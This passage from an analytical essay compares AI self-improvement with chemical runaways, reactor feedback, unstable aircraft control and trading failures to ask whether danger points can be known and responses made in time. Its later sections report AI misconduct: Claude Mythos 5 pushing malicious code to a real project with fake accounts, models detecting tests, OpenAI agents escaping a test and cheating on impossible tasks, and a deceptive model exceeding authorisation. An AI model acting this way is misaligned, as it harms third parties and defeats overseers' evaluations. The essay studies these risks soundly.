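times as long as the last. At r = 1 the doublings all take equally long. If the first one takes a year, the next nine go as follows.

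| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | × 0.89 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | × 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | × 1.35 | 3.3 years | 14.5 years | about 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r = 1.2, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 9.2 years. That cannot happen, so something outside the model must eventually stop the process. With r = 0.7, the growth rate falls, but this differs from a reactor shutting itself down because each improvement still helps with the next and the software never stops improving.

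To estimate *r*, economists need a field with records of both progress and effort. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and around 1.4 for image recognition. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who modelled this feedback loop in 2025, used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the low end of that range and 0.6 times as long at the high end. The central value suggests acceleration, but the range is too wide to establish whether the process would speed up or slow down.

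The estimates also have problems that more data of the same kind would not fix. AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, so an analyst who counts only the researchers will credit them with progress that came from the chips, and will overestimate *r*. The value of *r* would also probably fall as software approached its best possible form, just as the steam effect in an RBMK changed as the core aged.

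The weakest assumption may be that software twice as good does twice as much research. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, so the process slows down unless research effort grows by at least 78 per cent per doubling. It could easily grow by less. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half ten times faster, research overall goes only 1.8 times as fast. They might spend the other half waiting for experiments to run, and better software would not obviously shorten the wait for chips.

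Direct evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers is hard to get. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then. The results of a follow-up, reported in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR no longer trusted its method because many programmers would not take on tasks that they might have to do without AI. That reluctance is a sign that the tools had become useful, and it probably made the measured speed-up too small.

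A trial like this measures how much AI helps with programming, but it doesn't provide an estimate of *r*, because improvements could become harder to find quickly enough to outweigh even a very large speed-up. The trial is a reason to distrust the staff surveys that companies sometimes use instead, since the programmers in 2025 were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

### Computing power as stored fuel

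If a shortage of chips holds the loop back, then a stockpile of chips is dangerous in the way that 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate were. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument against Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in about 2030 to pause progress in AI software just before it became self-reinforcing, but would keep building data centres during the pause.

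The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make the software loop run about five times as fast. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the loop would run 25 times faster than it would have without the pause, so progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the loop would run about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

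In the model, more chips make every doubling quicker without changing *r*. If returns diminish fast, the stockpile produces a burst of progress that then slows. Forethought raises a worse possibility, that a lack of computing power might have kept the loop from ever taking off and the stockpile removes that obstacle. A pause meant to make AI safer would then have turned the feedback from self-limiting to self-reinforcing. The stockpile would also let more companies and countries start the loop, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected another was about to.

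The alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly, which follows Kletz's advice to keep less of the dangerous material on site. The drawback is that a shortage of computing power pushes developers towards compact models whose reasoning nobody can follow, while plenty of it lets them run large models that reason in words people can read. Forethought is unsure which is safer, but leans towards starting with less hardware, because a country can add data centres later much more easily than it can agree to destroy them. That argument seems reasonable. The 25-fold and 600-fold figures deserve less confidence, because they extend one rough estimate across a ten-thousandfold range that nobody has tested.

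### Measuring the sign of the feedback

The most useful experiment would time several doublings in efficiency in a row. A company would set aside a fixed number of chips and a fixed staff, let its AI systems do the research, and record how long each halving of the computing needed for the same result took. With *r* = 1.2 and full automation, the third doubling would take about 21 per cent less time than the first. With *r* = 0.7, it would take about 81 per cent more. Two or three doublings could separate these cases even with fairly noisy data, though values of *r* close to 1 would take much longer to tell apart.

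Companies have most of what they need to try this, but in normal business they buy more chips every year, and the new chips can hide a slowdown in the software. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because they rarely know how a company divides its chips between research and customers.

The company would also have to repeat the measurement as its methods changed, and to act on a bad result. Soviet engineers measured the steam effect for more than a decade and watched it turn positive. A prudent company would probably begin by testing on a small share of its chips, for the same reason that Fermi ran his pile at very low power. But the feedback might have a different sign in the full system. An engineer who tested an RBMK only at full power would have found that it damped a surge, and would not have learned that the same reactor amplified one at 200 megawatts.

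## Can the danger point be known before it is crossed?

Operators can manage a process that speeds itself up if they know where the danger begins and stay well short of it, as Fermi did with Chicago Pile-1. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where that point lies for AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI has one. Safety engineers would ask for a figure for the danger point and the evidence behind it. Chemical engineers can often supply both, because many of the reactions they run would wreck the plant if the cooling stopped, so they need to know the limits.

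### When heating and cooling cannot balance

A reaction that gives off heat warms itself and so speeds up. Its heat production rises roughly exponentially with temperature. The coolant removes heat in proportion to how much hotter the batch is than the coolant, so heat removal rises only linearly. The batch settles at a temperature where heat production and removal are equal.

On a graph, the heat-removal line usually crosses the heat-production curve twice. The lower crossing is stable, because if the batch warms a little, heat removal rises by more than heat production and the temperature falls back. Above the upper crossing, the reaction produces heat faster than the coolant can remove it. Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, calls the upper crossing the temperature of no return, and it corresponds to the limit U/a in the earlier cooling example. If the coolant gets warmer or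 its flow weakens, the two crossings move closer until they meet and vanish, leaving no temperature at which the batch can settle.

The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out in the 1920s when this happens. His condition uses a single number, ψ. It is the heat the batch would produce at the coolant's temperature, divided by the heat the cooling would remove if the batch were RT²/E degrees hotter than the coolant. *T* is the coolant's temperature in kelvin, *R* is the gas constant (8.314 J/mol·K), and *E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction responds to temperature. If θ is the batch's excess temperature in units of RT²/E, the batch is steady when

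ψe^θ = θ

Rearranged, this gives ψ = θe^(−θ), which never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.368. If ψ is any larger, no steady state exists.

For a reaction with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol and coolant at 80°C, RT²/E is about 10 degrees, which gives the following results.

| ψ | Steady temperature, above the coolant | Temperature of no return, above the coolant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 degrees | 26 degrees |
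| 0.30 | 5 degrees | 18 degrees |
| 0.36 | 8 degrees | 13 degrees |
| 0.37 | None | None |

A rise of less than 3 per cent in heat production moves the value from 0.36 to 0.37. Just before that rise, the operator's thermometer shows the batch holding steady at 8 degrees above its coolant, so it appears to be under control.

The limit is sharp only if we ignore that a reaction uses up its ingredients. *Thermal Explosions with Extensive Reactant Consumption* (1983) shows that when a batch uses them up fast enough, it always reaches a peak temperature and then cools. The limit then becomes a range in which the peak is very sensitive to the starting conditions. The critical ψ can be two or three times Semenov's figure, so an engineer who uses his figure errs on the safe side.

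ψ also depends on the vessel's size. A batch produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a vessel ten times as wide has ten times the ψ with the same recipe and coolant. A reaction that is stable in a flask may therefore have no steady state in a tank.

### Planning for a cooling failure

In Stoessel's method, engineers assume that the cooling will fail and work out what the batch would do next. The unreacted material keeps reacting, and the heat stays in the vessel. The temperature the batch reaches this way is called the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR. At that temperature a second reaction may begin, usually the decomposition of something in the vessel, and it can release far more heat than the first.

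Engineers estimate how long they would have from the time to maximum rate, which is roughly the time an uncooled batch takes to explode:

TMR = cRT²/(qE)

Here *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, *q* is the heat a kilogram releases each second at the starting temperature, and *T* is that temperature in kelvin. Take a mixture with c = 2,000 J/kg·K and E = 100 kJ/mol that releases 10 watts per kilogram at 100°C (373 K). The formula gives about 2,300 seconds, or 39 minutes. Lower starting temperatures give much longer times.

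| Starting temperature | Heat release | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 10 W/kg | 39 minutes |
| 80°C | 1.6 W/kg | 3.6 hours |
| 60°C | 0.2 W/kg | about 25 hours |

In the simple model, TMR is 1/*a*, where *a* is the growth rate of the heat release at the start. Because *a* rises as the batch warms, the heat release grows in that time by more than the factor of 2.7 it would reach if *a* stayed constant. The batch that starts at 100°C warms by only 8 degrees in the first 19 minutes and by 27 degrees in the first 35, and nearly all the rest of the rise comes in the last four minutes.

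Stoessel considers a runaway unlikely if people would have at least 24 hours to recover, and likely if they would have eight hours or less. The usual limit is therefore TD24, the temperature at which TMR is exactly 24 hours, which is about 60°C for this mixture. Finally, an engineer needs the maximum temperature for technical reasons (MTT). In an open vessel, this is the boiling point. In a closed one, it is the temperature at which the pressure reaches the permitted maximum. Boiling can help because vapour carries heat away.

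The order of these temperatures puts a process into one of five criticality classes.

| Class | Order, from low to high | If the cooling fails | What the designer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The batch neither boils nor decomposes | Nothing special |
| 2 | MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but boiling would come too late to prevent decomposition if the batch got hotter | Nothing special, if nobody leaves the batch hot for long |
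| 3 | MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The batch reaches its technical limit but does not decompose | Add protection, such as backup cooling |
| 4 | MTT, TD24, MTSR | The batch decomposes if boiling or venting does not hold it | Add protection that works reliably |
| 5 | TD24 below both MTT and MTSR | The batch decomposes before it reaches the technical limit | Redesign the process or provide emergency measures, such as dumping the batch |

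Designers can often change a process's class at the design stage. In one of Stoessel's examples, operators feed one ingredient into a reaction in acetone at 40°C over two hours. At most 30 per cent of that ingredient is unreacted at any time, so a cooling failure would raise the batch's temperature by 41 degrees to 81°C. This is above acetone's boiling point of 56°C but below the TD24 of 130°C, so the process is in class 3. If the operators added everything at once, the batch could reach 175°C, which is above the TD24, and the process would be in class 4.

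*The Thermal Risk of Autocatalytic Decompositions* (Dien, Fierz and colleagues, 1994) describes a weakness in the method. Some substances produce their own catalyst as they decompose. After a cooling failure, their temperature holds steady for a while and then surges, so a temperature alarm gives too little warning. Dien and colleagues held samples of one such substance at 240°C, cooled them and heated them again. The total time at 240°C before the surge was nearly the same as for fresh samples, because the catalyst had survived the cooling. A plant that leaves residue in a still and adds the next batch to it could therefore lose much of its safety margin, even at the same temperature.

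Even with the right model, small errors in its parameters can change the prediction considerably. Dien and colleagues found that a 1 per cent error in the activation energies changed the predicted time by about 15 per cent.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive that raises octane. Its two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had not worked with reactive processes before (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction*, 2009).

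Between 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. T2 then bought a second-hand reactor holding 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If the two vessels had the same shape, the large one had about a twenty-first as much wall area per litre to lose heat through.

The first full-size batch, in January 2004, gave off unexpected heat during the first step. T2 changed the recipe and added cooling to that step. Batch 5 ran away, and Batch 10 also got hotter than expected. After Batch 11, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, starting with Batch 42, T2 made the batches a third larger, using the same reactor and cooling jacket. It produced 133 batches at this size before the one that exploded.

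City water entered the jacket through a control valve and cooled the batch by boiling away. Operators started the cooling when the batch reached about 182°C, and they had no backup if any part of the system failed. An earlier version of the procedures listed the valves to open in an emergency, but the version in use in 2007 had no instructions for a loss of cooling.

On 19 December 2007 the reactor's temperature kept rising even though the operator had probably started the cooling. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague call the owners back to the site. Ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including the chemical engineer, and injured 32.

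Most of the violence came from a reaction that T2 had never tested for. In the first step, molten sodium was supposed to react with one of the other ingredients. If the mixture got hot enough, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, diglyme. This second reaction raised the temperature by 1,300°C a minute, according to *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student report by Prach and Zhao that applies Stoessel's classes to the accident. The reaction burst the Safety Board's test cells.

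Prach and Zhao put T2 in class 5. They give a TD24 of about 193°C, only 11 degrees above the temperature at which operators started the cooling, and an MTSR of about 199°C. The real TD24 was probably lower. By their account, the second reaction accelerated almost at once at 199°C, and a mixture that reactive would probably take much less than a day to explode at 193°C. T2 may well have been planning to run every batch above the real TD24.

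The reactor also had a vent closed by a metal disk designed to burst under pressure. Employees recalled that it was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, about 28 bar. A high setting is dangerous because the reaction is releasing heat faster by the time the vent opens. In one example from Stoessel's lecture, the reaction gives off 240 watts per kilogram when a valve set to 0.5 bar opens, but 450 when a valve set to 4 bar opens. He recommends the lowest practical setting, so that the vent opens during the first reaction. T2's disk opened too late, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the relief system could not have handled the runaway.

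The Board found that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the runaway hazard. T2's chemist had learned how to make the product from plenty of small tests, but a one-litre reactor loses heat so easily that the hazard doesn't show. A calorimeter, which measures the heat a sample gives off, would have been much more useful. The one Stoessel describes holds a gram or less and heats it to 300°C, well above the temperature at which the sodium attacked the solvent. The 133 larger batches that followed T2's small tests gave the company no information about that temperature, because they weren't meant to get that hot.

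### Castle Bravo

T2's owners lacked knowledge that other chemists had. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, were among the world's leading experts. They expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons and got 15.

About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6. A neutron striking lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected the other 60 per cent, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons inside the bomb broke up lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and left a neutron that could cause further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

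The calculation had left out a reaction, so more precise measurements of lithium-6 would not have helped. A safety factor of two, generous by most standards, would not have covered the error either. Nobody can work out from a calculation how large a margin to leave for something it omits.

### What a margin requires

To set a margin in advance, engineers need a measurement they can take while the process is still safe, a known law that connects the measurement with harm, and small tests that show what happens at full scale. A chemist who has measured the heat released by a gram of mixture can calculate how ten tonnes will behave, as long as the same reactions occur. T2 ran the wrong small tests, and the designers of Castle Bravo relied on an incomplete law.

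AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and set thresholds for taking stronger precautions. Anthropic has thresholds for how far its models can automate research and for how much they could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. People choose these thresholds and can change them, whereas a chemist cannot change TD24 by redefining it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the definitions of both thresholds, and a clearer definition may be an improvement.

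Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a line. METR, the evaluation group that ran the programming trial, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when it examined the report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

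This was nearly four months after the date in question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. An early warning is of little use if people can confirm it only afterwards, if at all. METR had also found in May that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

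In October 2026, METR published a review of a different section, on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

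Their reasoning is like relying on a chemical batch being too small to do damage. It is sound while the models' capabilities are limited, but Anthropic is trying to make the models more capable, and each success reduces the safety margin.

The law is the weakest part, because no formula converts a model's test score into the chance of a disaster, as TMR converts a heat release into a time. Developers also don't know whether results from smaller or earlier models will hold for the next one. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold for biological weapons, but he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

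### Models that notice they are being tested

A gram of solvent behaves the same way in a calorimeter as in a tank at the same temperature, but an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use because it can sometimes distinguish the two.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

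The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower attack rate fits both explanations. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they attacked less because they recognized the test, the test has become less useful and they may be no safer at all.

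Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave well, either. A model might attack a target because it assumes the target is fake. The institute checked this by telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and the attack rate did not fall. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fake, though it might not have believed what it was told.

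Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that such awareness may be more common than it thinks. In the worst case, a model would resemble the decompositions that Dien and colleagues studied, in which readings stayed steady until the surge. But no one has shown that a current model hides a serious danger in this way, and developers at least know to look for it.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

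AI companies have sometimes acted on their thresholds. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large advances in programming and hacking. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI discovered this only after building the model. Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, noted that Astra was still on course for a wide release despite the rating.

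In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within what users had authorised.

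OpenAI respected a margin here by giving up a planned release when a model failed to meet the standard it had set. This is more than T2 did after Batch 5, and it counts against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety margins. But the standard applied to release, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test in July. The standard also had no calculated link to harm, so nobody can say how far it was from the danger point.

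A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI may have fixed what was wrong, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had or whether the model had just become better at passing the tests.

### The case that progress is predictable

Optimists can point out that AI abilities have grown with some regularity. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizons of newly released models have grown roughly exponentially for years. If that continues, developers can estimate when a model will reach a given level and prepare beforehand.

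ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, a forecast of when models reach a given level of real ability could be off by about five months. The doubling time itself might also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test.

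A predictable doubling time would help developers decide how often to test. To detect that a model has crossed a threshold before it is more than about 20 per cent past it, they would need to test every quarter of a doubling time, which is once a month if the doubling time is four months. They would also have to test during training, because a single new model can exceed the previous one by more than 20 per cent.

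Critics doubt that METR's time horizon measures the right thing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original data succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half of the tasks, which was closer to real work. Those models are now old, and by June 2026, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. The criticism still applies to the choice of tasks, but it is no longer evidence that the agents are weak.

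We could correctly forecast from the trend in time horizons when a model will be able to do a month's work, and still not know whether that ability is enough for it to evade its owners' monitoring. In the same way, an engineer without Semenov's equation could not find a batch's danger point from its temperature.

### What evidence would settle it

Developers could find out whether tests on small models predict what large ones can do by recording forecasts and checking them. Before training a model, a company would use its smaller models to forecast the new one's dangerous abilities, with a range for each, and give the forecasts to an outside group. After training, the group would compare the forecasts with the results. The record would need to cover several generations of models and at least one big increase in computing power. Evaluators should pay more attention to the worst miss than to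 the average, because one error can be disastrous even when nearly everything else is right, as it was for the designers of Castle Bravo.

A second study would compare how often a model oversteps its instructions in tests and in similar tasks for actual customers. The tests are working if the two rates are close, for example about one in a hundred in each, but not if the model behaves well in tests and badly in use. Researchers could also try to suppress whatever inside the model detects that it is in a test, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. If behaviour stayed the same across several models, there would be much less reason to worry that awareness of being tested changes how models behave.

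Neither study yields a law like Semenov's, but a long record of accurate forecasts would justify a safety margin. Engineers used materials safely on that basis long before anyone could explain why those materials broke.

Letting others check may be the harder problem. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than tests of one model at release, which makes sense when companies use their most capable models internally first. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, because it might help competitors. Readers therefore can't check most of the measurements behind METR's conclusions.

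## Can people respond in the time available?

People can avoid a disaster without knowing where the danger begins if they notice trouble early and act before it spreads. Wiener doubted that people could keep up with fast machines, while Narayanan and Kapoor would automate the fast parts. Safety engineers would measure how fast the process grows and how long the whole response takes, and control theory has a formula for comparing the two.

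### Three facts about unstable systems

The formula follows from an argument in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture that Stein, who worked on aircraft controls at Honeywell, gave in 1989 and published in 2003. He worried that his colleagues had come to care more about elegant mathematics than about the dangerous machines people trusted them to run, and he reminded them of three facts. Unstable systems are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that engineers can calculate. Their controllers must not fail. Even with a working controller, an unstable system is stable only within a limited region, and a controller of limited strength cannot bring it back from outside that region, as in the cooling example.

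Stein illustrated the first fact with sticks. He could easily balance a long one on end in front of an audience, but a shorter one was harder and a very short one was impossible, because short sticks topple faster. If all the weight is at the top, the lean grows at a rate of √(g/L), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the length. A ten-foot stick doubles its lean about every 0.4 seconds and a one-foot stick about every 0.12 seconds. This growth rate, which Stein writes as *p*, is the same quantity as *a* in the earlier examples.

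### Bode's integral

A controller that corrects slow disturbances well tends to make some faster ones worse. Engineers describe this with the sensitivity, *s*, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance, so the controller makes a disturbance worse when *s* is above 1. Sensitivity depends on the disturbance's frequency, *ω*, which is how quickly it swings back and forth, in radians per second (one full swing a second is about 6.3 rad/s).

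The engineer Hendrik Bode found that the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, always comes to the same total. For a process that is stable without any control,

∫₀^∞ ln|s(ω)| dω = 0

and for one that grows at a rate *p* when left alone,

∫₀^∞ ln|s(ω)| dω = πp

For a stable process, any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable one, the deterioration is larger than the improvement, and the difference increases with the growth rate. This holds for every controller that stabilises the process, however well designed. Stein called the fixed total "dirt" and compared control engineers to ditch diggers, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

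In theory, a designer could spread the dirt so thinly over the endless range of high frequencies that nobody would notice it. Real equipment doesn't allow this, because above some frequency Ω it no longer responds as the designer expects. Stein calls Ω the available bandwidth. It is the fastest rate at which the controller works reliably, and nearly all the dirt has to fit below it. The lowest pile comes from spreading it evenly, with the same sensitivity at every frequency up to Ω and no effect above. The integral then becomes Ω ln(s) = πp, so the best achievable sensitivity is

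s = exp(πp/Ω)

This is about 1.4 when Ω is ten times *p* and about 23 when they are equal. In the second case, an error of roughly 4 per cent in how the equipment responds could make the system unstable. Stein recommends a ratio of at least ten for aircraft. He puts the limit for a human hand at 10 to 15 rad/s, and the table uses 12.

| Process | Growth rate *p* (per second) | Fastest reliable control Ω (rad/s) | Best achievable sensitivity |
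|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-foot stick, by hand | 1.8 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Three-foot stick, by hand | 3.3 | 12 | 2.4 |
| One-foot stick, by hand | 5.7 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Three-inch stick, by hand | 11.3 | 12 | about 20 |
| X-29 aircraft, by computer | 6 | 40 | 1.6 |

Stein used the final rise in power at Chernobyl to estimate a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, which is about the same as the ten-foot stick's. A hand can move fast enough to control growth at that rate, but the reactor's control rods took 18 seconds to go in.

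Bode's integral applies to steering a process while it runs. Switching the process off is easier, but delay makes both tasks harder in much the same way. A response that takes time *T* cannot follow changes much faster than 1/T, so πp/Ω grows with delay, as *aT* did in the cooling example.

### The X-29

In the table, the X-29 is about as manageable as a ten-foot stick, but those figures leave out its designers' requirement that it resist slow disturbances well. Meeting that requirement increased its sensitivity to disturbances at other frequencies and raised the lowest achievable peak sensitivity to about 1.75. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Military standards required a margin of 45 degrees, but Stein calculated that at most about 35 was achievable.

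Several teams had worked on the controls with modern design software, which hid the problem. They did not agree that the limit was real until late in the project, after heated arguments. Nobody found a controller that met the standard, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption.

The sensors worked at 120 rad/s or more, but the fuselage began to bend at about 40 rad/s and the computers could follow signals only up to 30 or 40 rad/s, so better sensors would not have helped. The slowest part of a control loop limits how fast the whole loop can respond. Similarly, a company that buys a monitor able to read an AI agent's output in a second gains little if the person it alerts takes an hour to decide what to do.

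Stein's second fact also meant that the X-29 had to be built to keep flying when a computer failed. Even very good electronics fail about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so engineers run several copies and let them outvote a faulty one. Three copies can survive one failure and five can survive two. But identical copies share any mistake in their design, so they all produce the same wrong answer. The X-29 therefore carried three digital computers and three simpler analogue backups that worked differently.

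The Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in 1989 during one of its first test flights. Its computers commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could, and the aircraft began to swing out of control. The pilot survived. Engineers redesigned the controls, but another Gripen crashed from similar causes in 1993. Their second redesign fixed the problem, so iteration worked as its defenders say it should, but only after two crashes.

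### The five-second pause of 2010

Financial exchanges face processes that are too fast for anyone to steer by hand, so they have automated part of the response. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis (futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index) between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, FOW's summary of the official findings. By 2:45:28, the waiting orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day, according to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash*.

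At that second, a safety function at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back, and prices steadied and began to recover.

The function guards against a feedback loop. Many traders leave stop orders, which tell the exchange to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, explained days after the crash that the exchange's computer checks for a series of waiting stop orders that could move the price beyond a set amount, and pauses trading if it finds one. During the pause, new orders can come in and restore the balance between buyers and sellers.

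Nobody could have diagnosed the crash in five seconds, but prices could recover without a diagnosis. The market rose even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

Recovery after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it, but CME Group, which runs the exchange, has better evidence. It compared the E-Mini with a fund that held the same shares and traded on the stock market, which had no such pause. The two fell almost in step until the pause, when the E-Mini stopped falling and the fund kept going down. CME has an interest in praising its own system, and this was one episode, but the difference is hard to explain if the pause did nothing. Halts can also go wrong, as China's did in 2016.

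### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what followed.

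The missed server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched that program on, so when the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders carrying the signal started it again. The program was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. It kept trading because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count, and nobody had tested the program since.

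Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

This was closer to Wiener's bottle factory at computer speed than to a runaway in the strict sense, because the trades did not cause more trades at an ever faster rate. The owners had full authority to stop it, but they lost a fortune while they worked out what was wrong.

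From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old program by name. These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and people generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up on the firm's main risk screen. But the screen raised no automatic alarm and did not show the position limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

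Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They guessed that the new software was causing the problem and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old program then started running on those servers too.

### Limits that act before anyone decides

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, already required US brokers to guard against this. Brokers must have controls designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset capital or credit limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders outside set sizes and prices.

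With an automatic control, the computer checks each order before sending it and blocks any that would break a limit, so nobody has to notice a problem, find its cause or decide whether it is serious. People make the decision in advance, when they choose the limit and have time to think.

An automatic stop would have helped Knight that morning. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

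Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly checked that the existing controls worked, and had not asked what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. When another fault cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed that fault but did not investigate further. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

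This kind of limit needs a quantity that a computer can measure and that rises with the harm. Brokers can use dollars or shares. AI companies can count an agent's spending, its requests or the number of other agents it starts, but such counts do not reflect much of the harm an agent can do.

### The July break-in, hour by hour

The break-in at Hugging Face gives the most detailed record so far of how long people take to respond to AI agents. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym inside OpenAI. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

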